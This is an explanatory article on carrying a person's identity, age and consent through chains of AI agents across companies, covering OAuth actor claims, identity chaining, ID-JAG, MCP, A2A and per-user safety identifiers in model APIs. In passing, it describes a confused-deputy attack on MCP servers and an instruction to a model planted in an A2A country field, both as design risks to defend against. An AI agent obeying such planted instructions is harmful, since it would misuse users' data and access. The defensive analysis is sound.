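In this procedure, the travel company's app sends Anna to the authorization server with a parameter called "requested_actor", which identifies the assistant. After she approves, the server returns a short-lived code tied to her, the app and the assistant. The app sends the code back along with the assistant's token. The server issues an access token only if the agent in the assistant's token is the one Anna approved, so a different agent at the same company could not use her approval.

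The resulting access token has Anna in "sub", the app in "azp" and the agent in "act". Under the draft, a consent screen should name the agent, the app and the permissions, but showing one is optional. The "act" claim therefore does not prove that Anna saw the agent's name.

An assistant can ask Anna in the chat window, "May I send this to the health service?" and record a yes, but Kasselman and colleagues do not accept that answer alone as authorization. The agent should have the authorization server confirm it with her, perhaps through a notification on her phone. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications does not suit approvals needed in the middle of a task, which is when an agent may turn out to need another company's help.

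### Identifying each actor consistently

The travel company and a rival could both have an agent called "travel-assistant". RFC 8693 allows an actor claim to include an issuer as well as a name, but doesn't require it. McGuinness's profile makes the issuer mandatory and recommends a claim for the type of actor:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "travel-assistant",
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
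  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

Here "iss" identifies the organisation whose naming system the agent's identifier belongs to, which may differ from the issuer of the token itself. The same type claim can appear at the top level, where the value "user" shows that the subject is a person. This would help the health agent, since "sub" can identify either a person or software. If an actor's type is missing, the receiver must not guess it, and a receiver that sets rules by type should apply its stricter policy for unknown actors.

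The profile also requires each system to set a maximum number of actors in a chain, and McGuinness recommends support for at least four where chains cross between companies. A server must reject a chain that is too long and must not drop the oldest names to make it fit. The chain in Anna's example has three actors, so one more call would bring it to four.

McGuinness leaves open whether a given agent may act for a given person. The health company and the travel company still have to agree on that, or rely on a wider scheme that both have joined. The profile gives them a consistent way to identify the agent their agreement covers.

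Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in "client_id", while McGuinness uses "client_id" only to identify the registered software and puts the agent in "act". A health agent built to look for "act" could therefore treat a token that follows Kasselman and colleagues as if no agent were involved. When the two companies connect their systems, they need to agree on which field identifies the agent.

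### Proving each step and what the person confirmed

Nested "act" claims are only as reliable as the issuers that copy them from token to token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain over several exchanges, or for how much of the chain to reveal. They propose six profiles, with options for disclosing the full chain, part of it or only the actor. A pharmacy, for example, may not need to know which travel company Anna used.

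Each agent can also sign its own step. An IETF draft that accompanies the Actor Profile adds a claim called "actor_proofs", for which each agent signs a statement confirming that it took part and naming the target it authorized. The statements form a hash chain, in which each contains a digest of the one before it, so later changes are detectable. The receiver needs the agents' public keys from a source it already trusts.

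*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires two signatures for each step. When the health agent delegates to the clinic's agent, the health agent and the authorization server both sign a record of the delegation. Before signing, the server checks that the clinic's agent will receive no more authority than the health agent has, so the health agent can't widen Anna's permission on its own.

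The framework combines six specifications, four of which are companion drafts. It relies mainly on rules written in a policy language called Rego, rather than on broad permissions such as "read" and "write". In its shopping example, an agent can add items to a cart only if the amount is $50 or less. A rule for Anna could allow only advice about one trip.

The access token also includes a signed record of the person's confirmation, with the text on the screen, their response, and the time. None of the other proposals described here comes as close to putting consent in the token. A record that Anna pressed a button under "Get vaccination advice for Kenya" is good evidence that she wanted the advice, but not that she consented to the processing of her asthma details. The receiver should also compare the text with the Rego rule, because the software enforces the rule and the text is only an interpretation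 of it.

The framework also requires the "sub" claim to contain the person's identifier at the service that receives the request, not the one the agent uses internally. The authorization server matches the two identifiers. The health agent would therefore receive "anna-4821" and could find Anna's record without knowing her customer number at the travel company.

### What the IETF has adopted

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone revises or replaces it. Adoption by a working group means that the group has agreed to develop the text. It does not make the text a standard. The documents differ in status as well as in where they put the agent's identity:

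| Document | Where the agent appears | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693) | "act" | IETF Proposed Standard |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | "act", with the app in "azp" | Individual draft; last revision August 2025, expired February 2026 |
| McGuinness | "act", with the agent's issuer and type | Individual draft of 30 April 2026; expiry date 1 November 2026 |
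| Kasselman and colleagues | "client_id" | Adopted by a working group; replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims |
| Liu and colleagues | "act", plus a signed "delegation_chain" | First version, July 2026; expiry date 7 January 2027 |

The WIMSE group, which works on identity for software that runs across several systems, adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft. The minutes of a June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record Kasselman's argument for the draft that AI agents are software, so existing standards already cover much of what they need, and the task is to find the missing parts. The draft shows which existing standard to use at each point and defines no new protocol. It also advises against fixed API keys and gives a minimum list of events to log, which includes the person an agent acted for, if there is one.

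*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, applies this framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never gives to another, which would make it possible to tell apart agents that share one registration.

An operator building a chain in late 2026 can rely on RFC 8693, a finished standard that already permits adding an issuer to each "act" claim. The newer claims are riskier to depend on because their names and rules may change, and the companies at both ends have to support them.

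### One token, one subject

Anna's token works because the request concerns only Anna. The "sub" claim holds a single string and the exchange request takes one subject token, so the travel assistant cannot put all 30 travellers in the subject field. If it repeated the field 30 times, the JWT standard would require the health agent's software either to reject the token or to keep only the last value, omitting the other 29 travellers from a token that otherwise looked normal.

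A group identifier such as "party-88" fits in the field but does not identify any individual. The travellers cannot go in nested "act" claims either, because the health agent would interpret them as a chain of agents acting for the subject. McGuinness's profile has the same limit, since it covers one line of delegation from one subject. With standard tokens, the assistant would need a separate exchange for each traveller, and each exchange would need that person's subject token, which someone who has never signed in may not have.

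Separate tokens would still not have to state anyone's age, residence or consent to processing. Jones and colleagues also advise issuers to include as little personal data as possible. The health agent could fully verify a delegation token for a German 15-year-old without learning whether a parent has authorised the use of his health details.

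## Passing the person's identity to another company's agent through MCP and A2A

Anna could get a delegation token because she had linked her health account to the travel assistant. Without that link, the travel company knows her as customer-30711, the health company knows her as anna-4821, and neither knows that both IDs belong to her. The travel company's authorization server can sign a token about customer-30711, but the health agent has to reject it, even if everything in it is true, because the agent accepts only tokens from its own company's server.

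The assistant could instead call with the travel company's own token and write Anna's name in the request, but the health agent would then be relying on unsigned text to identify her. MCP, a protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both leave most of this problem to OAuth.

### Identity chaining between two companies

In identity chaining, one company's authorization server confirms a person's identity to another company's server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) builds the method from existing parts of OAuth. The IETF's steering group has approved the draft, according to Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026). In August 2026 it was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a Proposed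 Standard.

If the travel company and the health company have agreed to trust each other's servers and exchanged public keys, Anna's question takes six steps:

1. The travel assistant finds the address of the health company's authorization server, for example in metadata that the health agent publishes.
2. The assistant sends its token about Anna to the travel company's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the health company's server. This is an ordinary token exchange.
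3. The travel company's server returns the grant, a short-lived signed JWT about Anna.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the health company's authorization server.
5. That server verifies the signature, confirms that the grant is addressed to it, works out which of its own users the grant concerns, and issues an access token.
6. The assistant calls the health agent with the access token.

The health agent needs no new software for this. It receives a token from the server it already trusts, with anna-4821 as the subject.

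Either server can translate customer-30711 into anna-4821, but the companies have to work out for themselves which identifiers match. If the health company's server cannot identify the person, it must refuse the request. A traveller who has never dealt with the health company cannot get a token this way unless the company first creates an account for him.

Either server can also add, remove or change claims. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a bank removes a customer's account type from a grant meant for a payment company but keeps the transaction limit, which the payment company needs. The travel company could leave out Anna's passport number and include her age band. The draft does not define a format for such claims, so both companies would have to agree on what the age band's values mean.

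Anyone who steals a grant can try to use it. The draft suggests short lifetimes (its example grant lasts 60 seconds), single use, and a check on which software presents the grant. It also recommends addressing each grant to only one server, so that the health company's server can't present Anna's grant to a third company. The health company's server should not issue refresh tokens, because the assistant could use them to keep getting access after Anna had logged out or lost her account at the travel company.

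The health company still depends on the travel company's honesty and security. An intruder who controls the travel company's authorization server could sign a grant for any traveller the health company can identify.

### ID-JAG, step by step

Identity chaining leaves many details open. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies them for a common case, where both companies already let people sign in through the same identity provider. This is a service that lets a person sign in once and then use many applications. The provider issues a grant called an ID-JAG, short for the draft's title.

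Suppose that Anna's employer arranged the trip, and that employees use their work accounts to sign in to the travel company's app and the health company's portal. Anna signs in to the travel app, which receives an ID token, a signed statement from the employer's identity provider that she has signed in. The assistant then calls the health agent without an access token. The health agent refuses and points to metadata that names its authorization server. If that server supports ID-JAG, the assistant's software sends the employer's identity provider a token exchange request with these parameters:

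| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| subject_token | Anna's ID token | Identifies the person |
| subject_token_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token | Marks the subject token as an ID token |
| audience | https://login.health.example | Names the authorization server that will receive the grant |
| resource | https://advice.health.example | Gives the health agent's address |
| scope | vaccination-advice | Limits what the assistant may do |
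| requested_token_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag | Asks for an ID-JAG in return |

The software also proves that it is the travel app. The identity provider must check that Anna's ID token was meant for that app, which stops another app from using a copy. It then applies the employer's policy. If the policy lets the travel app act for Anna at the health company, the provider returns an ID-JAG:

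```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "e-2093",
  "aud": "https://login.health.example",
  "client_id": "travel-app",
  "jti": "7c1f20b9",
  "iat": 1791372600,
  "exp": 1791372900,
  "resource": "https://advice.health.example",
  "scope": "vaccination-advice",
  "aud_sub": "anna-4821"
}
```

The employer's provider uses the subject "e-2093" to identify Anna to the health company. The optional claim "aud_sub" adds the health company's own identifier for her, if the provider knows it. The "jti" number is unique to this grant, which expires five minutes after the provider issues it.

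The assistant's software sends the ID-JAG to the health company's server in a parameter called "assertion" and also authenticates itself to that server. The server must reject the ID-JAG if it is addressed to a different server or if its "client_id" does not match the software that presents it. Even if the ID-JAG passes these checks, the server can grant less access than it lists, or none. If the server grants access, it issues an access token, and the assistant repeats its call to the health agent with that token.

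If Anna has no account at the health company, its server may immediately create one from the claims in the ID-JAG. This is convenient, but a person can end up with an account at a health company without knowing it.

### What an ID-JAG leaves out

An ID-JAG must contain the first seven claims in the example, and none of them gives Anna's age, residence or consent. Optional claims can include her email address, when she signed in and how, such as with a second factor. The sign-in details are evidence that a person signed in, but she may have left her desk hours before the agent made its request. The grant may also contain other claims that are valid in an ID token, including the OpenID Connect claim for a birth date, though an employer would need a good reason to send its staff's birth dates to a health company.

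The agent's identity can also be lost. A request may include an actor token for the travel assistant, but Parecki and colleagues define no rules for checking it or for adding an "act" claim to the grant. They leave this to later extensions and warn that software might combine Anna's valid token with an unrelated agent's token. Until the companies agree on such rules, the health company can rely only on the travel app's "client_id".

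In the party of 30, the employer's identity provider can confirm the identities only of people with work accounts. The four minors almost certainly have none, and neither do adults who came as an employee's guest. The same method works with a customer sign-in service, so the travel company's login could confirm its customers' identities if the health company trusted it. But it could not do this for a 12-year-old who has no account and is only listed in someone else's booking.

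### MCP: a token for each server

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects a client, such as the travel assistant, to servers that offer tools and data. A server can use an agent to answer requests. For example, the health company could run an MCP server with a tool called "vaccination_advice" that passes questions to the company's agent.

Authorization is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the 28 July 2026 revision, covers only connections over HTTP, which one company's agent would normally use to reach another's. A server running on the same computer as its client takes its credentials from that computer's environment. If the travel company runs a tool server this way with one stored password, the server has no token identifying the traveller a call concerns.

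When a server uses authorization, the client must send an access token with every HTTP request. In the standard flow, the client opens a browser window where Anna signs in at the health company's authorization server and approves the access. The client must name the target server in the "resource" parameter, and that server must accept only tokens issued for it.

The audience check protects Anna from other services she uses. Suppose she also connects the assistant to a currency converter, whose operator receives a token for the converter with each call. If the health agent accepted tokens meant for other servers, the operator could send it Anna's token and ask about her vaccinations.

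Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received, a practice it calls token passthrough. Anna's token names the travel app. If her clinic accepted that token from the health agent, the clinic's log might show the travel app as the caller, and the clinic could not set separate limits for the health agent.

The same document warns about the confused deputy, a trusted intermediary that an attacker tricks into using its access on his behalf. An MCP server may connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed registration. Once Anna has approved that registration, the outside service may stop asking for her consent. An attacker could then register his own client with the MCP server and use her earlier approval to get a token. The MCP server must therefore ask for her consent to each newly registered client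 before it sends her to the outside service.

### When the MCP server has to call somebody else

Suppose the health agent needs Anna's vaccination record from her clinic. Under the MCP rules, it may act as a client of the clinic and use a separate token issued by the clinic's authorization server. The rules do not specify how it gets a token for Anna.

It could send Anna a link to the clinic's sign-in page. MCP has let servers do this since its November 2025 revision, but someone has to be there to open the link, and nobody is there during the travel company's nightly check.

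Identity chaining would work without Anna's involvement. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give an example in which a service that receives a request then acts as the client for the next one. The health agent would exchange Anna's access token at its company's authorization server for a grant addressed to the clinic's authorization server. This requires an agreement between the health company and the clinic.

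An ID-JAG helps less here. The health agent cannot reuse the travel assistant's grant, because each grant is for one receiving authorization server. To request its own grant, the health agent would need an ID token or refresh token for Anna that the identity provider had issued to the health company's software. It might have one if Anna had signed in to the health company's portal. The access token that arrived with the request is not on the draft's list of tokens that a client can exchange for an ID-JAG.

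A developer's easiest option is to call the clinic with the health company's own credentials and put Anna's name in the request. This complies with the ban on token passthrough, but the clinic receives no signed statement about Anna. The ban prevents one misuse of her token but doesn't help pass her identity to the clinic.

Even the first MCP server may learn little about the person. MCP allows a client to act on its own behalf, and its token need not name anyone. The health company could add an "age" field to its tool, but the travel assistant's language model would normally fill it in, perhaps by guessing from the conversation. That number would be weaker evidence than an age that the travel company's server had looked up and signed.

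### Replacing consent screens with an employer's policy

The standard MCP flow can require an approval for every combination of employee and server. With 500 employees and 12 servers, that makes 6,000 approvals. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension, replaces them with a policy that an administrator sets once at the employer's identity provider.

Parecki (2025) introduced the idea in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* to spare employees from connecting each service by hand and to let administrators see and control which servers the company used. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June 2026 that the extension was stable and named Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters. The ID-JAG text on which the extension relies was still an Internet-Draft, due to expire on 22 November 2026, so its details could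 still change.

The extension uses the exchange described above. Anna signs in to the assistant with her work account, the assistant requests an ID-JAG, and the employer's identity provider checks her role or group against the policy. If the policy allows the request, the assistant trades the ID-JAG for an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* instructs clients not to send her to the server's own approval page.

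Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorises a connector (a link between Claude and another service) once, and it is already there when an employee first opens Claude. Previously, an administrator enabled the connector for the organisation and each employee then authorised it.

There is a good case for this. An employee may not know what a server's permissions mean, and when she leaves the company, somebody has to find and cancel every approval she gave. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, adds that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that companies using MCP also complain about repeated prompts. If Anna clicks "Allow" forty times in her first week without reading, the clicks are poor evidence of what she wanted. In addition,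 much of the data belongs to the employer, which is entitled to decide who can read its sales figures.

Her medical history is different because the employer's policy can authorize the assistant to ask the health agent about her, but it does not record her agreement to the use of her health details. Model Context Protocol describes individual approval as ideal for consumer applications because it gives people control over access to their data. That reasoning also applies to an employee's personal data, even if she reaches it through a work account. Under the GDPR, an administrator's approval cannot replace her explicit consent.

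Parecki and colleagues write that the receiving server need not obtain the user's consent "again" when it accepts an ID-JAG. "Again" suggests that the user consented earlier, but the identity provider checks only an administrator's policy. Anna may have signed in that morning to book a train. The draft does not require the health company's access token to show whether she saw an approval screen, so the health agent cannot infer consent from the token.

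Central control also gives the employer new information. In the ordinary OAuth flow, the identity provider has no record of one application connecting to another. With ID-JAG, it receives a request that names the health company and often the permission. If the permission were called "hiv-prevention" instead of "vaccination-advice", the employer's log would contain something Anna might never have told a manager. A health company that accepts ID-JAGs should choose permission names that reveal nothing about a person's condition.

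Two practical claims for the extension need qualification:

- **Revocation.** Model Context Protocol states that revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. The provider can immediately refuse new ID-JAGs, but the health company's server has already issued an access token. In the draft's example, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. The health company would need shorter tokens or a live check to stop access sooner.
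- **Account matching.** The receiving server should match people by the subject claim and may use the email address for accounts that existed before the extension. If an employer gives a former employee's address to a new one, a match by email could open the wrong health record.

The health company can accept the employer's policy as authority and still ask Anna for consent. Its authorization server still controls the access tokens it issues, so the company could give the assistant general travel advice immediately and withhold anything that uses her medical history until she consents on the company's own page.

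All of this also depends on support from the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server. According to the charter of Model Context Protocol's interest group for the extension, it has value only when all three work together. If one of them doesn't support it, the assistant has to return to individual approvals or, worse, to a shared key.

### A2A: what the message contains

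A2A suits work that takes longer or involves several exchanges. The Agentic AI Foundation summarizes it as four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent and how to authenticate to it, a Task is a unit of work, a Message contains text or data, and an Artifact is the task's output. The caller cannot see the called agent's internal workings.

The credentials travel outside the message, usually in an HTTP header. The health company's Agent Card might require an OAuth token, or only an API key, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* allows in a header, a cookie or the web address itself. An A2A 1.0 request could look like this:

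```http
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Host: advice.health.example
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-1",
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-51",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Which vaccinations are needed for Kenya?" }],
      "extensions": ["https://travel.example/ext/location/v1"],
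      "metadata": {
        "https://travel.example/ext/location/v1": {
          "country": "DE",
          "observed_at": "2026-10-07T11:30:00Z"
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats one machine-readable file as the authoritative definition of the protocol. The protocol's message format has fields for identifiers, a role, the content, metadata and extensions, but none for the end user's identity. For the health agent to learn from a signed source that the question concerns Anna, her identity has to be in the access token.

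The role doesn't show whether a person was present, because the travel assistant's messages are marked ROLE_USER even when a nightly job produced them. If a developer copies these messages into a language model's conversation as "user" turns, the model may treat another company's software as a person who can give consent.

A2A leaves each server to decide what an authenticated caller may do. The health company could check Anna's permissions, or it could give everyone at the travel company the same access. The second choice can leak data between travellers. Version 1.0 has a ListTasks method, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's list of changes. If all 30 travellers' questions arrive under one company credential, and the health company separates tasks only by credential, any agent with that credential could use it to list everybody's questions.

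### Sending a fact through an extension

The location in the example uses an A2A extension, an agreed addition to the protocol named by a web address. The health company would list the extension in its Agent Card. The travel assistant would then name the extension in the message and put the location data under the same address in the metadata. The two companies could define extensions for age bands or consent records in the same way.

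An extension gives both companies a fixed place and format for a fact, which is an improvement over a sentence such as "she's in Germany at the moment", but it doesn't guarantee that the fact is true. The assistant might have taken the country from Anna's phone, her billing address or a guess by its language model. An intermediary that can read and forward the message could also change "DE", because it is in the metadata, which the access token's signature doesn't cover.

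A2A's guidance on extensions tells developers to treat data from another party as untrusted input. The health agent's software should accept only known country codes and reject old or impossible times. It should make these checks before passing the data to the language model, because an attacker could put an instruction to the model in the country field. A value that passes is still only a statement by the travel company. That may be enough to choose which country's travel leaflet to send, but it is weak grounds for relaxing a child's protections.

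### Asking for approval in the middle of a task

The health agent may discover during a task that it needs Anna's clinic record. In A2A 1.0, it can set the task to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and wait. If the travel assistant cannot decide, it can set its own task to the same state and pass the request to whoever called it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes how the request moves back along the chain until it reaches someone who can answer, ultimately a person.

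This gives Anna a say when the need for her record becomes clear. But as AGNTCY points out, the specification deliberately does not define what her permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If Anna answers yes to "May the health service see your clinic record?", the health agent might read her vaccinations once, or her whole record for the next year. Each agent along the chain may also have reworded the question before she saw it. AGNTCY, which develops its own identity service for agents, argues that the missing parts are a verifiable identity for the agent and permissions limited to the task.

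If a token lacks a permission, MCP recommends that the server list all the permissions the current operation needs. The client can then request a new token from the authorization server. If the authorization server shows an approval page, Anna can see the list there.

An A2A operator can get a similar result by requiring a new access token before the task continues. The token's audience, scope and expiry time then set the limits that the task state lacks. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting services, documents a version of this in which its gateway returns the state "auth-required" if it finds no second access token. The caller can then send the token in the data part of a message.

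Placing a token in the message is risky because the message may pass through a language model, a conversation log or another agent. Kasselman and colleagues bar models from any access to credentials. A safer design would have Anna approve the request at the clinic's authorization server, which would give the token directly to the health agent's software. The message would then need to contain only a notice that the task can resume.

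With 30 travellers in one task, a single unanswered request could hold up the other 29.

### Transaction tokens for A2A

A draft profile would bring OAuth transaction tokens to A2A. These short-lived tokens fix the details of one transaction and carry them through a company's internal services. They could help in A2A because each agent in a chain can rewrite the message for the next one. If the health agent asks a second agent about Anna's asthma, and that agent asks a third about her medicines, the third may receive a message that omits her age. A transaction token could carry her age band unchanged alongside both messages.

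The three agents would have to belong to the same trust domain. To reach the clinic, the health agent would again need a token that the clinic accepts, obtained through identity chaining or some other agreement.

### What each protocol provides about the end user

| Protocol | Requires | Permits | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | A person whom the receiving authorization server can identify | Either server to translate identifiers and add facts such as an age band | A format for those facts, and any record of consent |
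| ID-JAG | The person's identifier, the requesting software, one receiving server and an expiry time | Email address, details of the sign-in, an actor and other ID-token claims | Rules for identifying the agent, and the person's own approval |
| MCP authorization | When in use, a token for this server with every HTTP request, which the server must not forward | No authorization at all, or a token that names no person | A standard way to get a token for the same person at the next service |
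| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | An employee's work sign-in and an employer's policy that allows access | Access without an approval screen | The employee's consent, and everyone without a work account |
| A2A 1.0 | A role on every message, and whatever authentication the called agent demands | User facts in extensions, and a pause for approval during a task | A field for the end user's identity, and the meaning of an approval |

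## Using the per-user identifier fields in model APIs

The health agent usually has to make one more call, which the travellers never see, to a language model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It sends each question through the provider's API, an interface for other companies' software. The provider knows the health company as its customer but has no account for Anna. The health company can attach a safety identifier, an opaque string that stands for one person, so that the provider can tell her apart from other users. The identifier is meant for tracing abuse, so it reveals much less about her than a token could.

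### What goes in the field

OpenAI calls its field "safety_identifier". A request from the health agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "input": "Which vaccinations are needed for Kenya?",
  "safety_identifier": "k7Q2xw9dLm41"
}
```

In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks for a string that uniquely identifies each user and recommends hashing a username or email address, which converts it to a scrambled string of fixed length. For visitors who haven't logged in, a developer can send a session ID. The value should stay the same across requests. OpenAI recommends the field for products where individual users interact with a model, but does not require it. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, the field replaces an older parameter called "user".

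Anthropic's equivalent is "user_id", inside an object called "metadata". *Create a Message*, the reference for Anthropic's main API, describes it as an optional field for a random ID, hash or other opaque value of up to 512 characters, and tells developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says the IDs help the company pinpoint violations, and advises developers to store an ID for each API call so that they can find the content in their own systems.

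An ordinary hash of an email address may not conceal the address, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. If the travel company and the health company hash Anna's address in the same way, they also get the same value, so a provider that serves both could connect her travel questions with her health questions. Each company can avoid both problems by using a random ID or a hash computed with its own secret key.

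Google appears to have no equivalent in its Gemini API. *Abuse monitoring*, which Google last updated in April 2026, describes how Google may limit, suspend or close a developer's access, and mentions no per-user field. Google Cloud also warns that it may suspend the customer. In *Feature request*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a developer whose customers talk to Gemini from their phones complains that one bad user puts the whole API key at risk. The developer asks Google to put a user ID that those customers could not change inside the temporary token each phone receives.

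### What OpenAI does with the identifier

OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. A per-user identifier allows OpenAI to act against one user before it acts against the whole organisation.

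Models normally stream an answer, showing the words as they are produced. OpenAI's mildest measure against a user who may be breaking the rules is to delay streaming while it runs more checks, which it may do for any such user. If the answer fails them, the request stops and the user sees none of it; otherwise streaming begins.

When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier. Later requests with that identifier return an "identifier blocked" error, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Its guide describes the block both as a loss of all access to OpenAI's models and as an error on GPT-5 requests, so a developer shouldn't count on other models accepting the identifier. The developer can route warning and deactivation notices about an identifier to its own support or investigation staff. The developer must also prevent a blocked person from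 opening a new account, and its whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

OpenAI currently applies these measures to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they are relevant to a health agent. A traveller who asks how manufacturers weaken a virus for a vaccine may only be curious, but if OpenAI blocked them by mistake, they would have no remedy from OpenAI. The health company should have another way to help a blocked traveller, such as a nurse or a printed leaflet.

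The rules for cybersecurity are milder. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models it classifies as High or Critical cybersecurity risks. If a company sends no per-user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the entire organisation. If the company does send them, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. A company that needs access back before the seven-day period ends can contact support.

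In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure service, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, temporarily blocked a company's whole resource. Alvarez had expected Azure to refuse only a problematic request, and mentions that medical students may upload study material with explicit medical terms. The post doesn't establish the cause of the block, but a health agent's traffic would contain similar language.

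An identifier sent in one OpenAI API or session does not carry over to another. If Anna types one question and speaks the next, the health agent may use the Responses API for the first and the Realtime API for the second, and it has to send her identifier to both. When her phone connects directly to OpenAI for a voice session, the health company's server should send the identifier in a header when it creates the session's temporary secret. OpenAI then binds the identifier to that session.

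### What the provider still does not know

The provider cannot verify that an identifier belongs to a real person, or to the same person as yesterday. A badly built health agent might generate a new identifier for every request, and OpenAI could then not use it to link requests from the same user. A dishonest operator could give a blocked user a new identifier.

The identifier also doesn't include the user's age, location or consent. If the model should treat a traveller as a 15-year-old in Germany, the health agent has to state that as ordinary text in its instructions to the model. The provider's rules for developers who serve minors apply whether or not the agent sends an identifier.

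OpenAI's guides to the safety identifier don't describe a separate field for a user's age, and Anthropic's list of request parameters doesn't include one either. Anthropic's "inference_geo" parameter sets the region where Anthropic processes the request, not the user's location.

Anthropic's user profiles, a beta feature, come closer to describing a person. The health company registers an end customer once, receives an ID for the profile, and sends that ID in a header with later requests. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* gives seven details that a profile can hold about the customer:

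- country
- account status
- type of entity, such as a business
- a hash of the email address
- a hash of the name
- the date the customer joined
- the company's own reference for the customer

Anthropic doesn't verify any of them, and none includes an age or a consent record. A profile can also hold up to 16 free-form entries, so the health company could add one called "age_band", but Anthropic doesn't describe any effect on the model's answers.

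A profile can also hold a trust grant, an approval whose status is active, pending or rejected. The example in Anthropic's reference is a grant for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a company can create a link that sends its customer to a verification portal. A grant for verified adults would fit the same structure, but the reference doesn't mention one.

### Whose identifier the health agent should send

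The travel assistant also calls a model, and it can send the travel company's identifier for Anna. The health agent then makes a separate call under the health company's account. The providers' instructions are written for one company and its users, so they don't specify whose identifier belongs in the second call.

If the request came with a delegation token for Anna, the health agent can use a random value it has stored for anna-4821. The two companies' values for her will differ, so a block on one does not automatically block the other. This limits the harm of a mistaken block, but it also lets someone who is abusing the model continue through the other company.

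If the token names only the travel assistant, it is better for the travel company to create a stable random value for each traveller, for use only with the health company, and send it in an agreed place such as an A2A extension. If the health agent instead sent the provider one value for the whole travel company, a block would cut off all of that company's customers. When the provider blocks a traveller's value, the health company can report it to the travel company, which can look up the person. The health company never needs a name, but it has to trust that each value stands for one traveller.

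The same question arises with Anthropic's user profiles. *Create User Profile* distinguishes an "application" profile, for an individual user of a product built on the API, from a "passthrough" profile, for a company to which the platform resells access to Claude. The travel company is buying health advice, not access to Claude, so "passthrough" doesn't really describe it. A traveller fits "application" better, even though he uses the health company's product through another company's agent.

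Now suppose the travel assistant collects a question from each of the 30 travellers and sends them to the health agent together. If the health agent puts them all into one model call, that call has a single identifier field for 30 people. The agent can fill the field with a value for the whole party or with the organiser's value, or it can make 30 separate calls. The table shows what happens if OpenAI blocks the identifier because of traveller 9's question.

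| Identifier sent | Who loses access | What happens to traveller 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One value for the party | All 30, whenever the agent uses that value | Loses access with everyone else, and OpenAI cannot tell that he was the one who asked |
| The organiser's value | The organiser, including for her own later questions | Can still ask questions under his own value |
| 30 calls, each with that traveller's value | Traveller 9 | Loses access alone |

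When users share one identifier value, a wrongful block also affects all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 people each ask one question, and each question has an independent 1% chance of triggering a wrongful block. With a shared value, the chance that all 30 people lose access is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, so the expected number of people wrongly blocked is about 7.8. With separate values, it is 0.3.

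The health company would have to give the other 29 new identifier values to restore their access. OpenAI could not easily distinguish this from helping a blocked user return. If the health company never recorded who asked what, it could not tell the difference either.

The organiser's value is the right one if she typed all 30 questions herself, because the provider wants to trace her conduct. Using 30 separate values would attribute her words to people who wrote nothing, and OpenAI might block traveller 9 for something she asked. The health agent therefore needs to know who wrote each question as well as whom it concerns.

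When the travellers wrote their own questions, making 30 calls is the best choice for enforcement. The health agent can do this only if it can tell which question and facts belong to each person, and that depends on how it splits the bundle.

### Batches of separate requests

A batch interface accepts many model requests in one submission and returns the answers later. Unlike the party's bundled request, each item in a batch is a separate request with its own text and settings. The health agent can therefore put a different "safety_identifier" or "user_id" in each of 30 items. A block on traveller 9 should then stop only that traveller's answer.

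Anthropic's user profiles are less suited to this because the profile ID goes in an HTTP header. Anthropic accepts the header on batch submissions, but a header normally applies to the whole submission, so Anthropic would probably attribute all 30 items to one profile. A health company that registers travellers individually would then need to submit each traveller's requests separately.

### Passing the identifier through a gateway
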